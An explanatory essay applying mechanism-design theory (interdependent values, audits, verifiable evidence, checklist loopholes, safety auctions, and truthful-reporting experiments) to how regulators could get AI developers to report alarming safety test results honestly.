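In this example, a developer's only private information is whether its result was alarming. A real developer privately knows at least how risky its model is, how capable it is and how much a delay would cost. A rival's model may share the risk, and the rival can judge how far behind it is if it learns how capable the developer's model is, but the cost of delay falls mainly on the developer itself. The economist Sushil Bikhchandani points out that one number can't capture all the relevant information when others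 care about only part of it.

Suppose developer 1 has found a fault that both models share. Releasing the models would do harm $r$ to each developer. A pause would cost developer 1 an amount $c$ and developer 2 a known amount of 6. Only developer 1 knows $r$ and $c$. A pause is worth $r - c$ to developer 1 and $2r - c - 6$ to both developers together.

| | $r$ | $c$ | Value of a pause to developer 1 | Value to both | Better outcome |
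|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious fault, costly delay | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | Pause |
| Mild fault, cheap delay | 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 | Release |

The regulator wants a pause only if the fault is serious. But developer 1 gains 2 from a pause in both cases, so whatever payments the regulator attaches to the two outcomes, developer 1 faces the same choice. (A price of exactly 2 for a pause would leave it indifferent and free to choose correctly, but that price would be wrong for other combinations of $r$ and $c$.)

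The economist Eric Maskin described a case like this in 1992, and Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001) proved much more general results in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*. They assume that utility is quasi-linear and that participants' information is independent. They require only Bayesian truthfulness, and they let the designer use unlimited payments and ignore both the budget and voluntary participation. Even so, no truthful mechanism always picks the outcome with the highest total value if a participant has information that affects only the others' values and can change which outcome is best. In the example, once we know that a pause is worth 2 to developer 1, the size of $r$ is information of this kind.

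A second theorem covers participants who have one piece of information about each outcome, such as a pause, a restricted release and a full release. Let $a_k$ be the amount that one unit of a participant's information about outcome $k$ adds to its own value of that outcome, and $A_k$ the amount it adds to everyone's combined value. A truthful mechanism can be efficient only if

$$\frac{a_k}{a_{k'}} = \frac{A_k}{A_{k'}}$$

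for every pair of outcomes $k$ and $k'$ that are both sometimes best. If a developer's information about a pause matters equally to its rival, but its information about a restricted release matters only to itself, the left side is 1 and the right side is 2. The condition holds when values are private and when each participant's information affects everybody equally. Otherwise it would take a coincidence.

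Jehiel and Moldovanu (1999), in a draft of the same article, explain the reason by analogy with climbing a mountain, where the height gained is the same on every path. A truthful rule determines how fast a developer's expected gain grows as each part of its information changes, and these increases must add up to the same total along every path between two types. The increases that an efficient rule requires usually don't. If a developer's information is a single number, there is only one path, and efficiency is possible as long as information that raises the value of one outcome relative to another for its holder also does so for everyone combined. The first example meets this condition, since an alarming result adds 10 to the developer's own value of a pause and 5 to its rival's.

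*The Design of an Efficient Private Industry* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2003) studies what may be the closest parallel to AI developers, two firms competing for the right to produce. Each firm privately knows its fixed cost, which affects only its own profit, and its marginal cost, which also affects its rival's. For almost all profit functions, every rule that gets firms to report truthfully sometimes licenses the wrong firms, which can lead to too much or too little competition.

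A rule that isn't fully efficient can still come close. If $r$ and $c$ are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, always choosing the better outcome would be worth 2.23 on average. The best truthful rule charges developer 1 about 0.67 for a pause and achieves 2.03, or 91% of the maximum. If the list of types is finite, a computer can search for such rules, because the problem is still a linear program when utilities depend on everyone's types. The general form of the best achievable rule is harder to derive, and *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2005) lists it as an open question.

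The theorems don't cover correlated information, where one developer's result is evidence about another's model. In principle, bets on a rival's report can then restore efficiency, but the impossibility returns if payments are capped and the correlation is weak enough. Developers with similar training methods probably have correlated results, so they may be able to avoid the impossibility more easily than firms with unrelated costs.

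### Almost nothing is truthful in every case

Correlation doesn't help a designer who wants honesty to be best for every combination of developers' private information. *The Limits of ex post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) proves that when values are interdependent and participants have several kinds of private information, the only deterministic rules with a truthful ex post equilibrium are generally those that ignore the reports. A regulator could always require a pause or always allow a release, but couldn't base the choice on developers' reports.

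A truthful rule in effect offers each developer a menu of outcomes and prices. Both developers must prefer the same outcome, because a pause applies to both. So whenever developer 1 is indifferent between a pause and a release, developer 2 must be indifferent too. But the two developers usually weigh risk against capability differently, so a change in developer 1's information that leaves it indifferent will make developer 2 prefer one of the outcomes. The regulator can't correct this with prices, because the price each developer faces can depend only on the other's report.

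The theorem allows for exceptions, such as when a rival's information adds the same amount to the value of a pause whatever the developer has found, as in the example with 5. In that case, if both developers had private values of $r$ and $c$, the regulator could use payments to get a truthful rule that pauses whenever $r_1 + r_2$ exceeds $c_1 + c_2$. This rule would count the harm each fault does to the developer that found it, but not the harm to its rival. Real developers are unlikely to fit even this case exactly, because a rival's alarming result probably means more to a developer whose own tests were weak.

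The regulator could also relax the standard, so that honesty only has to be best given what the mechanism reveals. *Posterior Implementation versus Ex-Post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-Ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2007) gives an example that works under this weaker standard. A mediator that announced only whether there would be a pause would reveal very little, so developers would have less reason to regret their reports.

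### Settling payments later

All of these theorems assume that payments depend only on what participants report. In 2004, the economist Claudio Mezzetti proposed waiting to set payments until participants had seen how the decision turned out. Participants first report their types, and the rule picks an outcome. Each participant then observes and reports its own payoff, and receives a payment equal to the sum of the others' reported payoffs. Each participant's payoff plus payment equals the welfare of the whole group, so each wants the rule to pick the best outcome for the group and has a reason to report its type truthfully.

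In the example with a shared fault, developer 1 would have to cover developer 2's loss, which is 6 after a pause and $r$ after a release. With the serious fault, developer 1's total loss is $4 + 6 = 10$ after a pause and $6 + 6 = 12$ after a release, so it prefers a pause. With the mild fault, its total loss is $1 + 6 = 7$ after a pause and $3 + 3 = 6$ after a release, so it prefers a release. The later payment separates the two cases, which no immediate payment could do. The regulator could refund a fixed sum in advance without changing developer 1's choice.

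The second report is the weak point because developer 2's reported payoff changes only what developer 1 pays. Developer 2 therefore has no reason to report it accurately, and a developer that benefits from a rival's losses has a reason to exaggerate the harm. Jehiel and Moldovanu raise this objection and add that late payments encourage renegotiation and careless behaviour in the meantime. *A strict ex-post incentive compatible mechanism for interdependent valuations* changes the payments so that honesty is strictly best in the second stage, but it no longer guarantees subgame perfection, which requires that participants would still want to follow their plans at every later point.

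Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Mechanism Design*, replace the second report with data. Their setting has an unknown *state* $\omega$ that matters to everyone, such as how harmful a shared fault is. Each participant privately knows its own preferences $\theta_i$ and has a signal $s_i$ about the state, such as a test result. The mechanism runs in this order:

1. Participants report their preferences and signals.
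2. The rule picks the outcome $x^*$ with the highest expected total value.
3. The designer collects data and forms an estimate $\hat\omega$ of the state.
4. The designer calculates the payments.

Participant $i$ receives

$$t_i = h_i(\theta_{-i}, s_{-i}, \hat\omega) + \sum_{j \ne i} u_j(x^*, \hat\omega, \theta_j),$$

where the sum is the others' payoff, calculated from their reported preferences and the estimated state. The first term can be anything that participant $i$'s own report doesn't affect. The designer can collect part of the payment as a deposit when participants report, and correct it later.

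If the data reveal the state exactly, truthful reporting is an ex post equilibrium and the outcome is efficient, however many kinds of information participants have. For imperfect data, the main theorem shows that if the estimate converges on the true state as the data grow, the most anyone could gain by lying shrinks to zero, provided that payoffs and beliefs change smoothly. A further result shows that under somewhat stronger conditions, this gain shrinks at essentially the same rate as the estimate's error.

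Truthful reporting is an exact equilibrium even with noisy data if payoffs are linear in the state and the estimate is right on average. For example, if the mild fault does harm of 3 and the estimate is equally likely to be 1 or 5, developer 1 still expects to pay 3 after a release.

One of Bergemann and colleagues' examples would apply to a regulator choosing the length of a joint delay. Suppose the right delay is uncertain. Developer 1 always prefers a delay two months shorter than the right one, and developer 2 prefers exactly the right one. Each developer's loss is the square of the difference between the actual delay and the one it prefers. The regulator would estimate the right delay at 4 months from developer 2's test result alone and at 7 months from both results. In one version of the mechanism, developer 1 expects to receive $(7-4)^2 = 9$ for improving the estimate and to pay $2^2/4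 = 1$ for pulling the decision towards its own preference. It profits from a test result that changes the regulator's mind, even though the result lengthens its own delay. The regulator would need a fund for these payments.

### What would count as later evidence about an AI model?

Bergemann and colleagues designed their mechanism with online advertising and text from language models in mind, where a platform can quickly see what users click on. The closest equivalent in AI safety is probably a fault that often causes small problems. Over a million runs, a fault that affects one run in 10,000 would cause about 100 incidents and one that affects two in 10,000 would cause about 200, so the regulator could easily tell the difference. Capability is also fairly easy to judge after a release, because outsiders can test the model themselves.

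Rare catastrophes provide very little evidence about how dangerous a model is. Suppose a regulator thinks it equally likely that a model has a 1% or a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. After one year without a catastrophe, the regulator should still give the 1% figure a 49.8% chance of being right. After ten years, when nobody will be using the model anymore, that falls only to 47.7%. Counting small incidents doesn't solve this, because more data only improve the estimate of how often small incidents happen. The theorem requires an estimate that converges on the chance of a catastrophe, and nobody knows how closely that is related to the rate of small incidents.

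In theory, the regulator could avoid estimating the risk of a catastrophe by charging the developer for the full harm if one happened and nothing otherwise. The expected charge would then equal the expected harm. If a release has a 0.6% chance of causing the rival a loss of 1,000, the expected charge is 6, the same as for the serious fault. But under limited liability, a developer worth 60 could pay at most 60, so its expected charge would be at most 0.36 and it would prefer to release the model despite the serious fault.

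The regulator may also need to know what would have happened under a different decision. The payment of 9 for improving the estimate depends on how much worse a 4-month delay would have been, but nobody tried that delay. Advertising has a similar problem, because a platform can't observe clicks on an advert it didn't show. Bergemann and colleagues describe a lottery in which the platform occasionally shows the wrong advert to see whether people click on it. A safety regulator could hardly release a dangerous model early just to see what happens.

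The mechanism can also fail if one developer's preferences directly affect another's payoff. For example, a developer that is desperate to release soon may be a more dangerous competitor, and data about a shared fault wouldn't reveal how desperate it was. If the developer misreported its desperation, it could change the payoff that the regulator calculated for its rival, which would change the developer's own payment.

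A regulator could keep a copy of each model and test it again a year later with better methods. The later test would provide evidence even if the developers had paused and no accident had happened. But Bergemann and colleagues assume that participants know in advance how the estimate relates to the truth, and no developer can know this about a test that doesn't exist yet. A developer that expected the later test to miss its model's fault would expect a smaller charge for releasing the model, and so have less reason to report the fault today.

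## Can audits and hard evidence make false reports unprofitable?

The payments at the end of the last section depended on evidence that arrives after the decision. A regulator could also check a report when a developer makes it, by asking for proof or sending an auditor. In the two-developer example, either developer could send any report, so the rule had to make a pause uncertain whenever the reports differed. If lying becomes impossible or expensive enough, the rule can require a pause more often.

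*Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms* (2014) distinguishes two kinds of checking. Under *partial verification*, each type can imitate only certain other types. Under *probabilistic verification*, the designer catches a lie with some probability.

### Proof of danger and proof of safety

*Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) gives each type its own set of possible messages. For example, people can pretend to have arrived later than they did, but not earlier. In an automated search, this only removes constraints, because the computer can ignore lies that nobody can tell.

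If an alarmed developer can prove its alarm by showing the test transcript, and alarms without proof have no effect under the rule, a confident developer can no longer fake alarm. This removes four of the eight dominant-strategy constraints. But the best rule stays the same, because a confident developer never gained by faking alarm, and an alarmed one can still withhold the transcript and report confidence. The chance of a pause when reports differ, $q$, therefore stays at 60%.

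Now suppose only a confident developer can obtain a certificate, and the rule treats any developer without one as alarmed. This removes the other four constraints, including the one that limited $q$. The rule can pause whenever either developer is alarmed, with the usual payment of 4 when only one is. Welfare rises from 3.6 to the maximum of 4 without a public fund. A confident developer has no reason to hide its certificate, since it would lose at least 4 by doing so.

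AI tests can prove that a model has a dangerous capability much more easily than they can prove that it lacks one. The survey *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2025) compares someone who can play the piano with someone who can't. The pianist can prove her ability by playing a sonata, but the other person can't prove inability by banging on the keys, because a pianist could do that too. Similarly, working instructions for a weapon prove that a model is dangerous, while useless ones may mean that the model is incapable or that its developer didn't try hard to get a better answer.

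*Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) shows that if one type can pass a test and the other can't, the designer can reward the type that passes but can't reward only the type that fails, because the other would fail on purpose. A certificate based on failing a test of dangerous abilities therefore needs a tester who works independently of the developer and tries hard to make the model succeed.

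Proof of alarm still helps against developers that want to exaggerate a danger, such as the trailing developer in an earlier example that faked alarm to force the leader to pause.

### When the best rule relies on a lie

Partial verification can break the revelation principle when there are three types of developer, though with only two the designer can still consider only truthful rules. Suppose a developer's safety work is weak, adequate or strong, and each developer can make its work look one level better, but not two. The regulator wants to license only the adequate and strong developers.

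If the regulator licenses every developer that reports adequate work or better, weak developers exaggerate by one level and get licensed. If it licenses only those that report strong work, adequate developers exaggerate and get licensed, while weak ones can't exaggerate enough. The second rule licenses exactly the developers the regulator wants, but only because adequate developers lie. No rule of this kind under which everyone reports truthfully can achieve the same result.

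*Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021) gives the condition for the revelation principle to hold in its setting, which has one participant and no payments. If type A can pass as type B, and B can pass as C, then A must also be able to pass as C. The condition fails whenever developers can make a model look slightly safer but not much safer, which is probably common. The condition is harder to pin down when payments are possible. Auletta, Penna and colleagues (2011) acknowledged in *A response to "Mechanism Design with Partial Verification and Revelation Principle"* that Lan Yu had found a mistake in their version for quasi-linear utility.

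*Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017) restores the principle by separating what a participant claims from the evidence it has to show. In the example, a developer with adequate work would report it truthfully, and the regulator would ask for the evidence that normally shows strong work, which an adequate developer can produce but a weak one can't. Developers no longer have to lie about the quality of their work, although the regulator still relies on some of them to show evidence that makes it look stronger than it is.

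This repair requires a regulator that can demand particular evidence. In *Principled Mechanism Design with Evidence*, Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz find that this power is generally valuable to a designer who doesn't use lotteries. Strausz shows that an outcome that is bad enough for every type, such as a large fine, can replace this power, because the regulator can attach that outcome to any evidence it doesn't want to receive.

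### Audits that catch only some lies

Suppose the regulator can't get a reliable certificate but can send auditors. It needs to audit only when one developer reports confidence and the other reports alarm. If both report confidence, there is no pause, so an alarmed developer gains nothing by lying.

Let $d$ be the probability that the regulator catches a lie and $F$ the fine. A liar that gets caught still keeps the benefits of the pause and the payment. When both developers are alarmed, posing as confident now yields $10q - dF$ on average, and telling the truth still yields 6. The rule is truthful as long as

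$$q \le \frac{6 + dF}{10},$$

and the pause becomes certain when $dF = 4$.

| Chance of catching a lie | Chance of a pause with a fine of 20 | Fine needed for a certain pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | No fine is enough |
| 5% | 70% | 80 |
| 10% | 80% | 40 |
| 20% | 100% | 20 |

The 20% can mean that auditors examine every such report and catch one lie in five, or that they examine one report in five and always catch the lie. Even weak audits can therefore work if the fine is large. The audits that Brundage and colleagues recommend for the near future couldn't rule out deception, but this rule doesn't require that. Auditors have to find out whether the developer had seen an alarming result, which internal records and interviews may reveal. They don't have to judge whether the model is dangerous.

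Audits also fix a weakness of the 60% rule, which depended on exactly how much an alarmed developer values a pause. Once the pause is certain, an alarmed developer with an alarmed rival gets it whether it lies or not, so lying gains it only the payment of 4. The designer no longer needs to know whether the pause is worth 5 or 9. Rivalry still matters, because if each developer subtracts a quarter of its rival's payoff from its own, $dF$ has to be 5.5.

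The size of the fine may be a bigger obstacle than the quality of the audit. Suppose one unit in the example is worth $100 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million is then 0.01 units, and even if auditors caught every lie, it would raise the chance of a pause only from 60% to 60.1%. A European fine of 3% of turnover could reach 18 units for a company that turns over $60 billion, which would be enough if auditors caught about 22% of lies. Limited liability also limits fines, because a developer worth 60 units can't pay a fine of 80.

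Auditors may also accuse honest developers, especially when the evidence is as ambiguous as it was in METR's reviews of Anthropic. Suppose they catch 25% of lies but also wrongly fine 5% of honest developers. With a fine of 20, an honest developer expects to lose 1, so the regulator has to pay every audited developer 1 in advance. A liar then expects $10 + 1 - 5 = 6$, the same as from telling the truth. Only the difference between the two rates, here 20 percentage points, deters lying. An honest developer still ends up 19 worse off if it is wrongly fined, so it may refuse to join even though it breaks even on average.

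The regulator must also commit to auditing. Ben-Porath and colleagues make this point about costly verification, which Robert Townsend first studied in 1979. If the rule works, every report is true, so the regulator spends money on audits that only confirm the reports. A regulator that could choose freely would stop auditing, and developers would start lying. Suppose an audit costs 2 and always exposes a lie, and the fine is 20. A regulator that only wanted to cover its costs would audit only if it expected at least a tenth of the audited reports to be false.

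Random checks can make limited audit time more effective. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a participant that can show only one of its two documents. The designer asks for one at random and fines anyone who can't produce it, so only a participant with both documents can safely claim to have them. Similarly, a regulator could ask a developer for complete evidence on one of four risks, without saying in advance which one. A developer hiding an alarming result on one risk has a 25% chance of being asked about it, so a fine of 16 gives an expected fine of 4, which cancels the gain of 4 from hiding the result.

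Audits can even replace payments when the developers all want the same thing. Suppose a regulator has one government contract to award to either of two developers. The value to the public of choosing each developer depends on how safe its model is, and is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2. Each developer knows its own value, and an audit that reveals it costs 0.08. Ben-Porath and colleagues found the best mechanism for this problem in earlier work. The regulator names a favoured developer in advance and gives it the contract without an audit unless the other reports a value above a threshold, here 1.4. Otherwise, the regulator audits the developer that reports the higher value and awards it the contract if the report is true. The regulator avoids an audit 40% of the time, and neither developer can gain by exaggerating.

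### What would a clean certificate have to cover?

The certificate that raised $q$ to 1 had to be impossible for an alarmed developer to obtain. A high average detection rate doesn't guarantee this. Suppose there are ten equally likely dangers and the tests cover nine of them. On average the tests catch 90% of dangerous models, but a developer that has found the tenth danger in its model knows the model will pass. The tests therefore have to cover every danger that a developer might discover before the regulator does. Drawing tests at random from a large secret collection would help, because developers wouldn't know exactly which dangers the tests missed.

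Detecting rare faults takes many test runs. A model that misbehaves in one run out of 1,000 has a 74% chance of getting through 300 runs without a failure. The regulator needs about 3,000 runs to reduce this chance to 5%, or about 3 million if the fault appears once in a million runs. These figures assume that the test runs resemble real use.

Even a 5% chance of passing is too high if a failed attempt costs nothing. An alarmed developer that fails is simply treated as alarmed, so it might as well try. The regulator can require a deposit $D$ that it returns only if the model passes. If an alarmed developer would pass with probability $m$, it has no reason to try when

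$$D \ge \frac{4m}{1-m}.$$

At $m = 5\%$, a deposit of 0.21 is enough, but at $m = 74\%$ the deposit must be about 11.4. The developer must also pay a new deposit for each attempt. Otherwise, a model with a 5% chance of passing would have more than a 50% chance of passing at least once in 14 independent attempts.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar condition for companies that want to enter a market. If entry costs a fee $C$ and a licence is worth at most $R$, a model that should fail must have at most a $C/R$ chance of passing. In one of the paper's experiments, the fee is 15 and the licence is worth up to 250, so the limit is 6%. If the test is stricter than necessary, good models may fail so often that their developers also stay away.

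In the two-developer example, a strict test, which some safe models fail, does less harm because the designer can fall back on the 60% rule. If one developer is alarmed and the other has a certificate, a pause is certain. If the other reports confidence without a certificate, the chance of a pause is 60%. An alarmed developer still can't gain by lying. If half of confident developers can get the certificate, the overall chance of a pause when reports differ is 80%. The regulator should therefore prefer a strict test to one that a dangerous model can pass, provided that it refunds the deposits of confident developers whose models fail. It would have to identify these developers by other means, such as an audit, or alarmed developers would claim the refund too. It would also have to cover the cost of the tests, because a confident developer breaks even with or without a certificate.

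*Mechanism design for acquisition of/stochastic evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2026) analyses this kind of situation more generally, with participants who must search for evidence or whose tests have random results.

### Searching for rules when some lies are impossible

Zhang and colleagues study how hard it is to compute the best rule for one participant under partial verification. When the revelation principle fails, the problem is NP-hard, at least as hard as finding the best deterministic rule, which is NP-complete. This holds even if there are only two outcomes and every type prefers the same one, and allowing lotteries doesn't make the problem easier. Finding a licensing rule that relies on adequate developers exaggerating could therefore be very hard at a larger scale.

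If the principle holds, linear programming can again find the best rule with lotteries. Finding the best rule without lotteries remains NP-hard if types have different preferences, even when there are only three outcomes and each type likes outcomes less the further they are from its favourite. Preferences differ over a joint pause, because alarmed developers want one and confident developers don't.

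The search becomes much easier when every type has the same preferences, as when a regulator sets how long each developer must delay its release and all developers want to release as soon as possible. Without evidence, they would all send whichever report led to the shortest delay, so the regulator couldn't treat them differently. With partial verification, a truthful rule has to give each type a delay no longer than that of any type it can imitate.

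Suppose the right delay is 0 months for a good model, 6 for a middling one and 12 for a bad one. The developer of a bad model can make it look middling, but nobody can fake a good one. The regulator therefore can't delay the bad model longer than the middling one. If the two are equally likely, and each month of delay too few for a bad model does three times as much harm as each month too many for a middling one, the best rule delays both by 12 months. The middling model is delayed six months too long because the regulator can't tell it from a bad one, so its developer would benefit from a better test.

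For larger problems of this kind, Zhang and colleagues convert the choice of a rule into a network. Each way of cutting the network in two corresponds to a rule, and the cost of the cut equals the rule's cost to the regulator. Some links have infinite cost, which excludes any rule that would reward a feasible lie. Standard software can find the lowest-cost cut quickly. They also prove that the regulator gains nothing from lotteries if its cost is convex, meaning roughly that each further step away from the right outcome does at least as much harm as the one before. If the cost isn't convex, lotteries can be arbitrarily better.

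*Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money* (2018) examines when checks on reports can make payments unnecessary. Checks can't replace the payment of 4 in the two-developer example, because that payment persuades a confident developer to accept the pause, and even a perfect certificate doesn't change what the developer loses by pausing.

### How two failing models can pass a checklist

Regulators usually set a separate limit for each kind of danger. Suppose a developer may release a model only if it gives harmful help in at most 5% of test requests about biological weapons and at most 5% of those about cyberattacks. Neither of these two models meets the requirement, but a service that sends each request to one of them at random does:

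| | Harmful help with biological weapons | Harmful help with cyberattacks | Meets both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8% | 0% | No |
| Model B | 0% | 8% | No |
| Half of requests to each | 4% | 4% | Yes |

Someone who repeats a request often enough will get both kinds of help, so the mixed service is hardly safer than the two models it combines.

Singh and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. They consider a regulator that sees only a model's responses. A model's *evidence distribution* gives the probability of each possible test result. The regulator offers licences whose value depends on the results, and a company enters the market if it expects a licence to be worth more than the entry fee. The regulator wants to deter every company that breaks the requirement and keep every company that meets it. They show that it can do this if and only if the non-compliant evidence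 distributions form a closed, convex set. A set is *convex* if mixing any two members always gives another member, and *closed* if it includes its own boundary.

One direction of the proof is short. The expected value of a licence is an average over test results, so for the mixed service it is the average of the values for models A and B. If neither model could recover the entry fee, the mixed service couldn't either, so a regulator that deters both models also deters the mixed service, even though it meets the limits. The regulator would also deter an honest company whose single model gave harmful help in 4% of both kinds of request, because its test results would look the same as the mixed service's. The other direction uses a standard theorem about convex sets to find, for each compliant model, a licence that is profitable for that model but not for any non-compliant one.

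In a simulation, a company drew its results from an equal mixture of three banned evidence distributions. The company got a licence when the regulator tested its results against each banned distribution separately, but banning every mixture of the three as well kept it out.

Checklists are at risk because a model is non-compliant if it fails any one item. The non-compliant set is therefore the union of the sets of models that fail each item. Each of these sets may be convex, but their union usually isn't. Laws and company policies that set separate limits for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control could have this problem if regulators treat exceeding any one limit as non-compliance.

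The regulator could ban all mixtures of failing models, but it would then turn away the honest company with 4% on both tests. It could instead replace the checklist with one limit on the average of the two rates, such as 3.5%. This would stop models A and B and their mixture, which all average 4%, but it would allow a model that gives harmful help with biological weapons 6% of the time and never with cyberattacks. Few regulators would let good results on one danger make up for bad results on another. If the regulator could inspect the service itself, it could close the mixing loophole by requiring each model behind the service to pass every test on its own.

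For requirements that do meet the condition, Singh and colleagues suggest licences that work like a series of bets. The licence starts at the value of the fee, and the company stakes part of it on the result of each test. After $n$ tests it is worth

$$\pi_n = \min\left\{ C \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 + \lambda_i (h_i - \tau)\big),\; R \right\},$$

where $h_i$ is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, $\tau$ is the safety rate that the model has to exceed, and $\lambda_i$ is the stake. With $\tau = 0.95$ and a stake of 1, each safe response multiplies the value by 1.05 and each unsafe one by 0.05. Until the licence reaches the cap, its value grows by an average of 4% per test for a model that is safe 99% of the time, and not at all for one that is safe 95% of the time. A company with a failing model can't expect to recover its fee, whatever it stakes.

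The theorem covers one company at a time and assumes that its outcome doesn't depend on what other companies do. It therefore doesn't apply directly to a joint pause, where each developer's report affects the other's outcome. Singh and colleagues also acknowledge that real companies may avoid risk, miscalculate or coordinate with each other.

### Auctioning a reward for safety

A limit gives companies no reason to be safer than it requires. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes making companies compete for a reward. The regulator first rejects every model below a minimum safety level. It then pairs the remaining models at random and gives a bonus, such as a tax credit or a faster review, to the company with the safer model in each pair. This is an *all-pay auction*, because companies spend money on safety whether or not they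 win.

Let $p$ be the cost of reaching the minimum, $v$ the value of the bonus to a company, and $F(v)$ the share of companies that value it at no more than $v$. In equilibrium, the company spends

$$b = p + vF(v) - \int_0^v F(z)\,dz.$$

This is more than $p$ for any company with a chance of winning. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, for example, the formula becomes $b = p + v^2$, so a company that values the bonus at 0.4 spends 0.16 more than the minimum. Without the bonus, every company that entered would spend exactly $p$.

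Bornstein and colleagues simulated 100,000 companies and compared the auction with a simple minimum standard. The auction raised participation by up to 15% and average spending on safety by up to 20%. The gains were largest when the minimum standard was moderately expensive to meet, and almost disappeared when it was very cheap or very expensive. The 20% is a rise in spending, although the paper's abstract describes it as a gain in safety, and the last part of a safety budget may achieve less than the first. The companies in the simulation also knew how rivals' values were distributed. With only a few frontier developers, each would have to guess the intentions of particular rivals.

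The proposal assumes that the regulator can measure how safe each model is, using test data similar to the company's own. Bornstein and colleagues leave the design of such tests to future work and suggest that audits and the threat of legal action could enforce truthful reporting. If the tests are poor, a company can win the bonus by spending its money on passing them. Competition could make this worse, because an honest company would lose to one that had learned to look safe. Companies might also share less safety research, since helping a rival would reduce their own chance of winning.

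Two years later, Singh and colleagues worked on incentives for AI companies to comply with regulation, but they do not cite the auction proposal. Their mechanism requires less of the regulator's measurements because it allows for random variation in test results, but it gives companies no bonus for exceeding the standard.

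## Would developers tell the truth even if truth were their best strategy?

Every rule so far depends on developers working out their best strategy and following it. Laboratory bidders often fail to do this, even in the second-price auction, where bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) describes a 1987 experiment in which John Kagel and colleagues told each bidder what a virtual prize was worth to them in cash. In theory, the price should always have equalled the second-highest value. In sealed-bid auctions it did so at most 20% of the time, and prices were still far off after 30 rounds. Other bidders took part in a theoretically equivalent ascending auction, where the price rises until only one bidder remains, and it produced the right price 76% of the time.

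### Mistakes when careers are at stake

American medical graduates rank the hospitals where they would like to train, and an algorithm matches them to jobs. An applicant has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being able to gain from a false ranking, and the organisers advise everyone to rank jobs in their true order of preference. Rees-Jones (2016), in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, surveyed 579 of these students, and 17% said that their list did not show their true preferences. Only 5% gave strategic reasons. Some of the others may have meant that they put their family's needs first.

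Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, avoided this ambiguity by giving 1,714 students a similar task with known payoffs, shortly after the deadline for their real lists. The students ranked five imaginary hospitals, each worth a gift card of $7.50 to $50. Ranking them by value was the best strategy, but 23% of the students ranked them differently.

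Real applicants make the same kind of mistake. Applicants to graduate psychology programmes in Israel could rank funded and unfunded places on the same course separately. The funding came with no conditions, and the organisers had explained in several ways that honesty was best. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, examined 704 lists where this mistake could be detected. On 137 of them (19.5%), the applicant had ranked the unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one out.

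*Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (Shorrer and Sóvágó, 2023) found that 11% of college applicants in Hungary gave up a free chance of a tuition waiver. Between 12% and 19% of these choices cost the applicant a waiver, for an average loss of $6,600, so only 1% to 2% of all applicants lost money. People seem to make this mistake more often when they expect it to cost them little. An earlier version, *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, reports that the rate of mistakes quadrupled after a reform made waivers harder to get in some programmes.

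### When is honesty obviously best?

Suppose a bidder values a painting at $40, and the price in an ascending auction has reached $30. Quitting now would gain her nothing, and staying in until $40 can't leave her worse off than that, so she can see that she should stay without thinking about the other bidders. In a sealed-bid auction, a bid of $50 might win at a price of $30 while a bid of $40 might lose, so she has to compare the two bids case by case to see that $40 is better.

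Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, turns this difference into a definition. Telling the truth is *obviously dominant* if

$$\text{worst result of telling the truth} \;\ge\; \text{best result of lying},$$

where both sides cover everything that could still happen at the moment when the participant has to choose.

Li tested the idea on 144 people in groups of four. In the first five rounds, prices in sealed-bid auctions differed from the theoretical price by $8.04 on average, compared with $3.19 in ascending auctions. The same people also played a game in which they divided four cash prizes in a set order. When they submitted ranked lists in advance, 36% of games ended differently than they would have with honest play, compared with 7% when they took turns picking from the remaining prizes. A single round with new players and stakes twelve times as high gave similar results,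 40% and 8%.

Li's test can be applied to an alarmed developer in the two-developer example:

| Rule | Worst result of reporting alarm | Best result of hiding it | Obviously best to report? | Expected total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause only if both report alarm | 0 | 0 | Yes | 3 |
| Only developer 2 can buy a pause, for 4 | 2 | 0 | Yes | 3.5 |
| 60% chance of a pause if reports differ | 0 | 10 | No | 3.6 |
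| Compulsory pause if either reports alarm | 6 | 6 | Yes | 4 |

(The second row describes developer 2, since developer 1 has no say. Confident developers also have an obviously best report under the three rules marked "Yes".)

The 60% rule fails because an honest developer with a confident rival and bad luck in the lottery can do worse than a liar with an alarmed rival and good luck. Asking the developers one after the other doesn't help, because whichever goes first still doesn't know what its rival will report. If participation has to be voluntary, the regulator could instead offer developer 2 a pause for a fixed price, which is easy to understand. This lowers welfare by only 0.1, but it treats the developers unequally.

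A better explanation can also help. Li notes that people bid more truthfully in second-price auctions when the presentation makes the link to the ascending auction clear. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024), in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, taught 542 people about a matching rule in different ways. Of those who learned the traditional description of how the rule works, 76% calculated an outcome correctly on the first attempt. But this group scored 56% on questions about whether honesty was best, barely above the 54% scored by people who had learned almost nothing.

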